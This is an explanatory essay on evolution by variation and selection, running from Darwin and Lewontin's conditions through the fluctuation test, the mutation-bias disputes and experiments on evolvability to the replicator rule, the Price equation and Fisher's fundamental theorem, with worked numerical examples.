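# Evolution by trial and error: how variation and selection explain what persists, what fits its environment, and what acts as if it had goals

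## Variation, selection and retention: the basic pattern

In evolution by trial and error, variants arise, some last longer or leave more copies than others, and the next round starts from those that remain. Charles Darwin worked out the idea for plants and animals in the nineteenth century. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have since applied it to the immune system, learning, the growth of science and computer programs. In each case, they hope to explain how something can come to suit its surroundings when nobody who understood those surroundings put it together.

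The process has three parts. *Variation* is the differences among candidates that selection can act on. *Selection* happens when some variants survive or are copied more than others because of those differences. *Retention* is whatever carries a selected variant forward, such as heredity in an animal, memory in a learner or a stored program in a computer.

### The problem of fit

Many insects that eat leaves are green, and many that feed on bark are a mottled grey. The alpine ptarmigan is white in winter, and the red grouse is the colour of heather. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin thought these colours protected the animals from predators that hunt by sight, such as hawks. He reported that people in parts of continental Europe advised against keeping white pigeons because hawks caught so many of them. Elsewhere he pointed to the woodpecker, the beetle that dives through water and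 the plumed seed that drifts on a light breeze. These are all examples of *fit*, a match between the traits of a living thing and the demands of its environment.

Darwin started from the facts that organisms produce more young than can survive, that the young differ from one another, and that they tend to inherit their parents' traits. An individual with even a slight advantage therefore has a better chance of surviving and breeding, and its descendants will tend to have the advantage too. Natural selection was Darwin's name for this "preservation of favourable variations" and the loss of harmful ones.

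Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. Suppose that deer become more common in some district, or other prey scarcer, in the season when wolves are hungriest. The swiftest and slimmest wolves will then survive best, provided they are still strong enough to bring down their prey. Some of their cubs will inherit the same build, and if this repeats over enough generations, the district will have a fast breed of wolf, even if no wolf ever knew that speed would help. Speed in such a breed would be an *adaptation*, a trait that is present because of selection for what its earlier versions did. Darwin did not know what caused the variation and could make his argument without knowing, but the variation had to occur: "unless profitable variations do occur, natural selection can do nothing."

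### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to what he called its logical skeleton. A population will evolve by natural selection while three things are true of it:

1. Its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
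3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

*Fitness* here means a variant's expected success at surviving and reproducing in a given environment, which can differ from its actual success.

Most organisms carry their hereditary information in DNA, a long chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose order matters like the order of letters in a word. A *gene* is a stretch of the chain that affects some feature of the organism, *alleles* are alternative versions of one gene, and the *genome* is the full set of genetic material. An organism's *genotype* is the particular genetic material it carries, while its *phenotype* is the body and behaviour that develop from the genotype in a given environment. A *mutation* is a change in the sequence, often a copying error, while *recombination* reshuffles existing sequences, as in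 sexual reproduction. In some viruses, the hereditary material is RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA.

Antibiotic resistance is a familiar example of the three conditions. A few bacteria in a large population carry a mutation that lets them grow in the presence of a drug, the drug kills or slows the others, and the resistant cells pass the mutation to their descendants. Lewontin gives figures for a simpler case of resistance, without cells. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with nucleotides and an enzyme that copies RNA. Occasional copying errors produced variants, one of which could resist a chemical that inhibits copying. With the inhibitor present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant variant every 2.0 minutes.

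With the inhibitor present, the ratio of resistant to ordinary molecules grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/2.0 − *t*/4.1) in *t* minutes. If the tube had started with one resistant molecule for every million ordinary ones, the two would be equally common after about 78 minutes, provided supplies lasted. The resistant RNA was fitter only when the inhibitor was there. Without it, both kinds doubled every 1.0 minutes, so their proportions would have stayed the same.

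Lewontin stressed that the conditions are very general. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so offspring could resemble their parents because of genes or culture. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

The 1970 wording is too strict in one respect, though. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Only the trait has to be heritable, and Lewontin's own later version of the conditions required only that. Godfrey-Smith also warns against definitions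 that count offspring and ignore time. He imagines two kinds of cell that always divide in two, one faster than the other. Every cell has exactly two offspring, yet the faster kind takes over. The RNA experiment is similar, since the two molecules differed in how fast they were copied.

Two more terms distinguish roles that the word "individual" combines. A *replicator*, in Richard Dawkins's usage, is anything whose structure is copied, including any changes to it. The philosopher David Hull added the *interactor*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines as the thing that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. A wolf is an interactor and its genes are replicators.

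### Breeders and nature

Darwin built his case on a comparison with breeders. A cotton planter who keeps seed from the plants with the best down in their pods depends on variation and heredity, just as natural selection does. But the planter chooses for a purpose, while in the wild no one chooses and some variants simply survive and breed more than others. Some of Darwin's readers missed this difference and objected that the word "selection" implied conscious choice.

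Breeders can also select for traits that make an animal less likely to survive on its own. Pigeon fanciers had bred tumbler pigeons with very short beaks, and Darwin reported a claim that more of the birds they considered best died in the egg than broke out of it, so the fanciers had to help them hatch. He argued that in the wild a beak could become this short only slowly, with rigorous selection of the chicks inside the egg for beaks hard enough to break the shell.

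The line between natural and artificial selection is not sharp. Darwin described owners who keep their best dogs with no thought of changing the breed, but change it anyway. He also thought that female birds could produce the males' plumage and song by choosing the most beautiful or melodious males over thousands of generations. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. That is right as far as Lewontin's conditions go, because they hold equally on a farm and in a forest. But predicting which traits will result still requires knowing the standard by which variants are selected and who, if anyone, set it.

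### Campbell's general scheme

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that Darwin's pattern underlies every gain in knowledge and every gain in biological fit. He called it "blind variation and selective retention". The scheme requires a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent selection process, and a mechanism that preserves and reproduces the selected variations. Campbell's last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), repeats the core of the 1960 statement. The preserving mechanism need not be biological heredity, so the scheme can cover a rat learning a maze or a chemist testing a hypothesis.

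Campbell called an exploration "blind" when it goes beyond what anyone or anything already knows. If foresight had picked the right move, the knowledge would already have existed and none would have been gained. So in any real advance, he wrote, "the successful explorations were in origin as blind as those which failed." More exactly, variation is blind when a variant's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would be useful in the situation at hand. Biologists have used bacteria to test whether mutations are blind in this sense.

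An obvious difficulty is that animals and people seldom act by blind trial and error. A dog that sees a ditch can avoid it without first falling in. Campbell replied that all such shortcuts, including vision, are products of earlier blind variation and selection. He added that each shortcut also contains its own process of variation and selection, which substitutes for moving about and bumping into things, or for dying. The first claim is hard to dispute for eyes, but the second is much bolder and has to be shown separately for each shortcut.

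The immune system is one of the better examples of the general pattern. Lewontin describes Macfarlane Burnet's theory that the body contains perhaps 10,000 types of cell, each making one kind of antibody. A foreign substance reacts with the type that happens to match it, and cells of that type multiply. The body then produces the right antibody in quantity without advance information about what would invade it.

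*The trial-and-error method* (Heylighen and Turchin, 1996) lists two similar formulas alongside Campbell's phrase. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote of trial and error-elimination, in which people propose tentative solutions and discard those that fail. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied problem solving in people and computers, called their version "generate and test", in which one procedure produces candidate solutions and another checks them. Heylighen and Turchin would drop the word "blind" from Campbell's phrase. They argue that making informed guesses and removing the bad ones will also lead to evolution, and that the success of Darwin's theory shows only that blind variation is enough, not that it is necessary. Godfrey-Smith also allows selection to act on variation that already leans in a useful direction, but he adds that selection may then explain less. If the guesses are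 already good, whatever produced them explains much of the result.

Retention matters as much as variation and selection. In *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko (1995) describes a thief who has stolen a bank card but doesn't know its four-digit code. A wrong number gives no clue to the right one, so the thief may have to try all 10,000. If the machine confirmed each correct digit as the thief entered it, 40 tries would be enough. Selection is *cumulative* when partial successes survive in this way and later variation builds on them. Biologists use cumulative selection to explain complicated structures such as the eye.

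Variation and inheritance can also occur without producing any fit. Campbell's example was the Romance languages, which have branched and changed much as species do. He remarked that Portuguese is in no way adapted to Portugal, and that Romanian would serve there just as well with a dozen or so borrowed words for gathering cork. Gabora (2013) argues that the scheme misdescribes human creativity. When an artist makes a series of sketches, each sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches never compete under the same criteria. This is an objection to applying Campbell's requirement of a *consistent* selection process to creative work, but not to the scheme in biology.

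### Other explanations of fit

The oldest rival explanation is design. William Paley, an English clergyman, argued in 1802 that anyone who found a watch on the ground would infer a watchmaker, and that eyes and wings are even stronger evidence of a maker. Design explains watches well because we know from other evidence that watchmakers exist. Cziko objects that using design to explain living things leaves the designer to be explained. A designer able to make every organism would be more complex than any of them, and if that complexity needs no explanation, it is unclear why a watch's should. He grants that this does not prove there was no designer. Darwin pointed instead to organisms' useless organs and clumsy arrangements, which make sense as modifications of older forms but little sense as the work of a free and competent engineer.

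A second rival explanation is instruction, in which the environment shapes a thing directly, without discarding variants. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that giraffes acquired long necks by stretching for leaves and passed the added length to their young. Cziko identifies two gaps in this account. First, exercise strengthens a blacksmith's arm, but walking wears out the soles of shoes. The growth of muscles in response to work is therefore itself a case of fit, and Lamarck had no explanation for it beyond a "power of life". Second, the parent's changed body would have to transmit its changes to the egg or sperm. August Weismann argued in the 1880s that body cells cannot do this. He cut off the tails of several generations of mice, and their descendants' tails grew no shorter.

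Instruction does happen elsewhere, as when a locksmith puts a blank key into a lock, reads the marks the lock leaves on the brass, and files the key to match. Copying a program to a computer also gives it new abilities without any trial and error on that computer. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism producing fit currently works by selection. Cziko defends the weaker claim that such mechanisms must have arisen through selection earlier.

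Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue for something close to this by elimination. When a process regularly meets a requirement it could have failed to meet, the reason is luck, prior guidance, or selection against the failures. Luck is a poor explanation of regular success. Guidance must itself have a source, which must in turn be explained by luck or selection. The argument works well against anyone who treats guidance as a complete explanation. It tells us less about particular cases, where guidance may explain nearly everything of interest and the selection behind it may have happened long ago.

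The last alternative is self-organisation, the appearance of order from the interactions of many parts. Water heated from below can form a regular pattern of circulating cells, which lasts as long as the heat flows. Nobody designed the pattern, and no earlier generation of cells competed to produce it. Bickhard and Campbell accept such cases but distinguish organisation from fit. The pattern is orderly, but it does not suit any task or way of life. They also find something like selection in some of these processes. When a crystal grows in a solution, molecules drift at random, and only those that reach its surface in the right position and orientation stick. The crystal leaves no offspring, so this counts as selection only if lasting can stand in for reproducing.

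## What it means for variation to be blind

Blind variation means only that a variant's usefulness does not affect its chance of arising. Suppose a drug makes every mutation in a bacterium ten times as frequent. Resistance mutations will then arise ten times as often, but so will mutations that do nothing and mutations that kill the cell, so the variation is still blind. It would be *directed* if the drug raised the rate of resistance mutations because they help against the drug. Some search methods are not blind. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, calculates which small changes should improve the score, and a language model that proposes changes to a program draws on what it has learned from other programs.

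Mutations can be blind without being equally likely. DNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, which allow twelve single-letter changes. Four of these are *transitions*, which swap A with G or C with T, and the other eight are *transversions*. If all twelve were equally frequent, a third of single-letter mutations would be transitions. In ordinary *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, about 54% are. Biologists call this departure from equal rates a *mutation bias*.

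Blind mutations also have causes. Horton and Taylor (2023) describe many of them in *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*. For example, the machinery that copies DNA tends to slip on a run of identical letters, and the letter C is more prone to chemical damage while the two DNA strands are separated. Someone who knew all the causes could predict where mutations are likely, but the benefit a mutation would bring is not one of those causes.

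Variation can be blind even if the mutation rate changes. Bacteria with damaged DNA can switch on enzymes that copy past the damage but make more errors. The extra mutations may help a stressed population by making a useful one more likely, but they are still blind if useless ones become more frequent too.

### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears as the bacteria burst. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have multiplied. Biologists disagreed for years about where the resistant bacteria came from. Some thought contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant, while others thought the resistant bacteria were mutants that had been there before the virus arrived. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, saw that the two hypotheses predict different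 amounts of variation between cultures.

Suppose first that the virus induces resistance. Each of the *N* bacteria in a culture then has the same small chance *p* of surviving the attack and becoming resistant. The mean number of survivors is *Np*. The variance, which measures how widely the numbers scatter around the mean, is *Np*(1 − *p*), or almost exactly *Np* when *p* is tiny. So across many similar cultures, the variance in the number of resistant bacteria should be close to the mean.

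Suppose instead that resistance comes from mutations that happen while the culture is growing. Mutants pass on their resistance, so a mutation *g* generations before the end leaves about 2^*g* resistant descendants. Early mutations are rare, because there are few cells to mutate. If *a* is the chance of mutation per cell per generation, about *aN*/2^*g* mutations will occur *g* generations before the end. Multiplying this by the number of descendants gives *aN*, so each generation contributes equally to the average number of resistant bacteria. But multiplying a quantity by 2^*g* multiplies its variance by 4^*g*, so the contribution to the variance is *aN* × 2^*g*, which doubles with each generation further back. Most cultures will therefore have few resistant bacteria, and an occasional one will have a great many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns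 less than the player puts in but occasionally pays a jackpot.

In their experiment 11, they grew ten separate cultures and counted the resistant bacteria in a sample from each. The counts ranged from 10 to 183, with a mean of 62 and a variance of 3,498. Induced resistance would have given a variance of about 62. As a control, they took ten samples from a single culture, so that the counts could differ only by chance in sampling. These counts had a mean of 51.4 and a variance of 27, so the counting method could not have produced the large fluctuations between cultures.

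Luria and Delbrück also used the theory to estimate the mutation rate. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria. If mutations occur independently and each culture has *m* of them on average, a fraction e^(−*m*) of cultures should have none, which makes *m* about 1.10. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, and they calculated a rate of roughly three mutations per billion cell divisions. In nearly every experiment, the counts varied even more than the theory predicted, perhaps because bacteria mutate more often when they are growing fast. This extra variation doesn't support induced resistance, which predicts less variation than the mutation theory does.

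Joshua and Esther Lederberg later reached the same conclusion by a method called replica plating. They pressed velvet onto a plate of bacterial colonies and then onto plates containing a virus or an antibiotic, so that cells from each colony landed in the matching position. Where resistant colonies grew, the Lederbergs could take siblings from the same position on the first plate that had never been exposed to the virus or antibiotic. By repeating this, they could obtain a pure culture of resistant bacteria with no exposed ancestors.

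### The dispute over directed mutation

These experiments proved that some mutations arise before they become useful. Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988) pointed out in *The origin of mutants* that the experiments could not rule out other mutations arising in response to need. A virus kills sensitive bacteria quickly, but resistance to a virus or to the antibiotic streptomycin appears only several generations after the DNA has changed, so a cell that responded to the attack with the right mutation would have died before the resistance appeared.

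Cairns and colleagues therefore chose a mutation that takes effect at once and a form of selection that doesn't kill. They spread *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the main food. The cells could survive there but could multiply only if a mutation restored their ability to use lactose. The plates had an average of 20 colonies after two days and gained about eight more each day. Withholding the lactose for one or three days delayed the colonies by the same amount of time. Mutants resistant to the amino acid valine, a trait that would have been useless on these plates, did not accumulate. Cairns and colleagues suggested that cells "may have mechanisms for choosing which mutations will occur".

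That would have been instruction by the environment, much as Lamarck imagined it. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer (2018), in *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress*, describe two later explanations that don't require such instruction. In the first, starvation raises the mutation rate across the whole genome, but only the cells that can now use lactose grow into visible colonies. In the second, the defective lactose gene still works very slightly, so cells that happen to carry extra copies of it can grow a little. As the copies multiply, there are more places where a repairing mutation can occur. The second explanation also accounts for the missing valine mutants, since extra copies of the lactose gene don't change the mutation rate elsewhere.

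Further experiments found many useless mutations among bacteria that had regained the ability to use lactose. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) concludes that this ruled out directed mutation. According to *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Cairns, who had proposed directed mutation, took part in the work that overturned it. Biologists still disagree about how much each explanation contributes.

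Researchers also disagree about how much stress raises mutation rates. *What is mutation?* argues that cells from bacteria to humans regulate mutation through their stress responses, and that this may be the rule. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer found that some of the evidence relies on standard calculations that wrongly assume no cells die. If four out of every five new cells die, the population must go through five divisions to grow by one cell, and every division is another chance to mutate. After correcting for deaths, they found that a low dose of the antibiotic kanamycin did not raise the mutation rate of *E. coli*. With another antibiotic, norfloxacin, the apparent increase fell from 14-fold to 6-fold. That is still a large increase in how often mutations happen, but there is no sign that the bacteria pick the ones they need.

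### Biased mutation

A bias can also make harmful mutations rarer or useful ones more common without any cell detecting what it needs. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported a bias against harmful mutations in a small flowering plant. They counted new mutations, before selection had much chance to remove any, and found 58% fewer inside genes than in the DNA nearby. In essential genes, the ones a plant can't do without, they found 37% fewer than in other genes, though their abstract gives a reduction of two-thirds. They linked the pattern to chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, which can attract the cell's repair machinery, and argued that natural selection could have produced the bias.

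Much of this may have been measurement error. Sequencing errors far outnumber real mutations in plants, particularly beside long runs of one letter, which are more common outside genes. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, rechecked 4,322 of the reported mutations with a conventional method, which confirmed only 3.7%. When they simulated random errors near runs of A or T, the pattern around genes was almost the same as in the original data on mutations in body tissue. With stricter filtering, essential genes no longer had a lower mutation rate.

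Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) conceded in their reply that they had missed some sources of error, and an *Author Correction* (2023) acknowledged that their software had read half of one dataset twice. But they defended the main result with more than 10,000 inherited mutations from several studies, which are easier to identify reliably. These mutations were also rarer within genes and in essential genes. The lower rate within genes disappeared in plants lacking a particular repair protein. This is stronger evidence than the original counts, because sequencing errors should be just as common in plants without the protein. It supports targeted repair of genes, but the size of the effect in essential genes is less certain.

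Even if Monroe and colleagues are right, the mutations are still blind in the sense defined above, because the repair machinery goes to marked DNA and would correct the rare mutation that happened to be useful at the time along with the harmful ones. Their finding does count against the stronger idea that mutations are spread over the genome with no relation to how much harm they do.

Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, changed the mutation bias of *E. coli* by deleting various DNA repair genes. This produced strains whose single-letter mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. They let mutations build up in each strain, picking colonies almost at random so that selection had little effect, and then measured the effect of about 100 single mutations per strain on growth rate. The proportion of beneficial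 mutations was highest in the strains that made mostly transversions and up to ten times lower in strains that made even more transitions than usual.

Sane and colleagues' explanation is that *E. coli* has been sampling transitions for a very long time and has already kept many of the beneficial ones. It has sampled transversions less, so more beneficial ones remain. If this fully explained the result, reversing other old biases should also help. They tested one, the tendency of G and C to mutate to A and T, and found that reversing it made no difference. Still, the experiment illustrates how useful variation can become more common while staying blind, since the strains had no information about which mutations would speed up their growth.

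A bias can also influence which adaptation evolves. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes an experiment by Couce and colleagues, who exposed 192 lines of *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines had an ordinary pattern of mutation and others had strong biases, and different biases led to different resistance mutations.

### Breeding bacteria that mutate in the right place

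In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) asked whether selection could build a bias towards useful mutations, and so improve a lineage's *evolvability*, its capacity to produce useful heritable variation. They worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that takes two forms in unshaken broth. The CEL+ form makes large amounts of cellulose and forms a mat at the surface, while the CEL– form makes none. The mat gives CEL– mutants a place to grow, and CEL– cells use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours CEL+ mutants because they can settle at the surface.

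The experimenters required each lineage to switch between the two forms repeatedly. They grew CEL+ cells in a vial for six days, spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for CEL– colonies. A single CEL– colony then founded the next vial, which had three days to produce CEL+. Since every vial started from one colony of the other form, the required form had to arise afresh by mutation. A lineage that failed went extinct, and they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Selection therefore favoured the cells that grew best within each vial and the lineages that could keep switching over many vials.

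Of the four populations, each with eight lineages, one died out. In two others, the lineages that took over had broken DNA repair genes, which raised their mutation rates across the genome at least 300-fold. The fourth population went through 80 switches without a change in its general mutation rate, but most switches came to depend on a single gene, and specifically on a seven-letter sequence within it, GGTGCCC.

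The gene limits cellulose production. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters garbles everything after it. This disables the gene, and the cell becomes CEL+. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, and the cell becomes CEL– again. When a sequence is repeated, the copying machinery sometimes adds or drops a repeat, and it does so more often when there are more repeats. In cells with six copies, this kind of mutation was more than 10,000 times as frequent in the gene as it was in the ancestor. As switching by this route spread, the share of lineages that went extinct per switch fell from 26% to 10%.

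Before the successful lineages spread, the gene and the DNA just in front of it had collected 24 mutations, which alternately disabled and restored the gene's function. Several of the restoring mutations made the cell read the gene more often, eventually at 30 times the original rate. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to error, which made the first duplication of the seven letters more likely. Each of the 24 mutations was immediately beneficial because it produced the form that could thrive in the vial at the time.

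In a follow-up experiment, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy. They made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day. Every lineage that made its first switch by dropping the extra copy failed at the next one. Lineages that had added three more copies survived, and by the tenth switch some had as many as 16 extra copies.

The repeats slip whether or not the surroundings are about to change, even though the bacteria appear to anticipate the change. Cells produce the wrong form as readily as the right one, and those with the wrong form fail to grow or never establish a population in a new vial. Selection built up a high mutation rate at one place in the genome, because lineages with that rate had survived earlier switches. The apparent foresight reflects what worked in the past, so it is useful only as long as the future resembles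 the past. If the experimenters had stopped alternating which form they required, the same slipping would have become a disadvantage. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more careful, and write that natural selection is a blind process whose products can appear to have foresight.

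They also admit that their rules were contrived and that such strict selection on lineages is probably rare in nature. Their best natural parallel is disease-causing bacteria, which have to keep changing to escape the immune system. Many of these bacteria carry similar repeats in the genes that affect their contact with the host.

### Guided guesses in human thought

Campbell held that seemingly guided guesses depend on earlier blind ones. Barnett's bacteria fit that description well, and the experimenters could check it because they had frozen samples from every stage. No such record exists for human thought, so people have argued more from definitions there.

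The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives formal definitions of sightedness, the opposite of blindness, and creativity in *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. He describes a possible solution to a problem by three numbers between 0 and 1: *p*, the probability that the person thinks of it at the start; *u*, how useful it will turn out to be; and *v*, how much the person already knows about its usefulness. The idea's sightedness is *s* = *puv*. Its creativity is *c* = (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*), so a creative idea must be original, useful and surprising. Using the standard formula to solve a quadratic equation has *p*, *u* and *v* all equal to 1, so it is fully sighted and not creative at all. A useful idea that the person was unlikely to think of and knew little about, with *p* and *v* both at 0.1 and *u* at 1, has a sightedness of 0.01 and a creativity of 0.81. If such an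 idea turns out to be useless, *u* is 0 and it scores zero on both.

A highly creative idea therefore can't be highly sighted. Most unsighted ideas may still be worthless, and a person has to test them to find out. Simonton accepts that the link between creativity and blindness is partly true by definition, and compares it to the statement that all bachelors are unmarried. For that reason, the link can't explain how people come up with ideas.

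His measure also differs from what biologists mean by blindness. Suppose an experienced chemist thinks of ten compounds, five of which work, while a novice's ten all fail. If the chemist has no idea which five will work, *v* is 0 and the measure counts all ten of the chemist's guesses as completely unsighted, even though they clearly favour useful compounds. To find out whether guessing is blind in the biologist's sense, one would have to compare how often people think of useful ideas with how often they think of useless ones.

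Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, argues that scientific guesses would fail such a test. The errors that change DNA have nothing to do with the reasons an animal survives. In science, however, the same background knowledge and mental abilities that help one person think of an idea also help others understand and accept it. Newton developed calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and it succeeded in large part because of its use there.

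However, variation is guided in biology as well as in science. According to Heintz, the philosophers Edward Stein and Peter Lipton, whom Simonton lists among Campbell's defenders, argued that earlier evolution biases variation in both, because new variants have to build on existing structures. Heintz replies that scientists have much more than this to guide them, including years of learning, which is probably not itself a process of blind variation and selection.

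Heintz accepts that the human brain evolved through blind variation and selection, so Campbell's claim holds for the mental abilities people are born with. But he finds little support in psychology for Campbell's further claim that each guided guess also contains its own blind search. A purely blind search would need an enormous number of trials, and an animal facing a predator has no time for them. To explain why Newton arrived at calculus, a historian would look at his mathematical training and the problems in mechanics he wanted to solve. The blind trials that produced human brains had ended long before, and they would have been the same whatever he had worked on.

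## How selection changes a population, step by step

Selection changes how common each variant is, however the variants arise. Imagine a population of birds in which a quarter have 8 mm beaks, half have 10 mm beaks and a quarter have 12 mm beaks. In one season, the 8 mm birds leave one offspring each, the 10 mm birds two and the 12 mm birds three. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each chick has a single parent.

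### The replicator rule

The average bird leaves 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2 offspring. Dividing each type's number of offspring by this average gives its *relative fitness*, *w*. (Here *w* is just the success each type turned out to have, and what fitness is in general is a harder question.) If *q* is a type's share of the parents and *q*′ is the share of the next generation that descends from it, then

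*q*′ = *q* × *w*

This is the replicator rule: new share equals old share times relative fitness.

| Beak | Old share *q* | Offspring per bird | Relative fitness *w* | New share *q*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10 mm | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

If chicks have the same beaks as their parents, the mean beak size rises from 10 mm to 10.5 mm in one generation, although no bird's beak has changed.

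If each type kept leaving the same number of offspring, the mean would be about 10.9 mm after the second generation, and about 97% of the birds would have 12 mm beaks after ten generations. The mean could never pass 12 mm, because the rule only changes the shares of types that already exist. A 13 mm beak would have to come from new variation.

### The Price equation

Offspring often differ from their parents, and biologists often care about the average of a trait more than the share of each type. George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he took up evolution, published an equation in the early 1970s that deals with both:

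Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

- *z* is a parent's value for the trait, here its beak size, and *z̄* is the average over all parents.
- Δ*z̄* is the change in the average from the parents to the offspring.
- *w* is a parent's relative fitness, as before.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. To find it, multiply each parent's distance from average fitness, *w* − 1, by its distance from the average trait, *z* − *z̄*, and average the results over all parents.
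- Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of Δ*z* over the parents, counting each parent in proportion to its relative fitness.

Gardner (2020) derives the equation in a few lines in *Price's equation made clear*. The offspring average is the sum of *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*) over all types, and the parent average is the sum of *qz*. Subtracting the parent average from the offspring average leaves the sum of *q*(*w* − 1)*z*, which is the covariance, plus the sum of *qw*Δ*z*. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the second sum the transmission term.

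In the bird example, the 8 mm birds contribute 0.25 × (−0.5) × (−2) = 0.25 to the covariance, the 12 mm birds contribute 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, and the 10 mm birds contribute nothing. Selection therefore adds 0.5 mm to the mean, the same result as the replicator rule. If chicks' beaks average 0.1 mm less than their parents', perhaps because food was short, the transmission term is −0.1 mm, so the net change is 0.4 mm and the new mean is 10.4 mm.

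Weighting by fitness matters when some parents' offspring differ from them more than others' do. Suppose only the chicks of 12 mm birds fell short of their parents, by 0.4 mm. These birds are 25% of the parents but produce 37.5% of the chicks, so the transmission term would be −0.15 mm, while a plain average over the parents would give −0.1 mm.

Heredity also enters through the transmission term. If the chicks of every type averaged 10 mm, the term would be −0.5 mm and would cancel selection. When inheritance is partial, animal breeders use a simpler formula, *R* = *h*²*S*, which Frank (2012) derives from Price's equation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. *R* is the change that appears in the offspring, *h*² is the heritability, or the fraction of the variation that parents pass on, and *S* is the change selection would make if inheritance were perfect. With a heritability of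 0.6, the birds' average beak size would increase by 0.3 mm.

### Why the Price equation predicts nothing by itself

The Price equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its symbols, so its two sides are equal for any two populations whose members can be matched as parents and offspring. An ornithologist who counted and measured all the chicks could fill in both sides, but would learn nothing about the next season from doing so.

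To predict the next season's change, the ornithologist would have to know or assume how many offspring each type of bird will leave and how the chicks will differ from their parents. Predicting further ahead also requires the full distribution of beak sizes and a rule for how fitness depends on beak size. A mean of 10.4 mm is not enough, because a population in which every bird had a beak of exactly 10.4 mm would have the same mean but no variation for selection to act on. Biologists call a model *dynamically sufficient* when it contains enough information to run forward over many generations. According to *A stochastic version of the Price equation reveals the interplay of deterministic and stochastic processes in evolution*, two simple cases are a population with only two types, where the mean determines the share of each, and a trait assumed to follow a bell curve.

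Matthijs van Veelen and other critics have compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one goal more than the opponent. Gardner answers that a child learning football needs to know this. In his view, the equation defines selection, which no model of a particular population can do. Frank himself had called it a "mathematical tautology", and he values it because it reveals connections between problems that look different.

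One such connection concerns altruism, behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring but benefits others. Biologists long argued over whether it evolves because it helps relatives or because it helps the group. Gardner explains that both sides were dividing up the same covariance. One side split it into the effects of an animal's own genes and those of its social partners' genes, and the other split it into differences between groups and differences within them. The equation is also not specific to living things. Frank (2025) applies it to learning algorithms in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*.

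The selection term also equals a slope times a variance. The variance of the birds' beaks is 2 mm² and relative fitness rises by 0.25 per millimetre, which again gives 0.5 mm. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, makes the more specific objection that this slope may not be the effect of the trait on fitness. Van Veelen simulated a population in which fitness depended on the square of a genetic score and had no separate linear part. Fitting a straight line to the data gave a linear effect of 0.984, where the true value was 0, and the equation still balanced exactly. The slope times the variance is the right amount of selection for that one generation, as Gardner insists. But a population with a different mix of scores would have a different slope, so anyone who wants to use the slope elsewhere must first find a model that fits the data.

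### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his clearest wording, which Gardner (2017) quotes in *The purpose of adaptation*, the increase in average fitness "ascribable to natural selection" equals the genetic variance in fitness. Genetic variance here means the part of the variation that comes from the added average effects of individual genes.

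The theorem follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The birds' relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have a variance of 0.125. If these differences are entirely due to genes whose effects add up, selection should raise average fitness by 12.5%. The average does rise by that much, from 2 to 2.25 offspring per bird, provided each beak size brings the same number of offspring as before.

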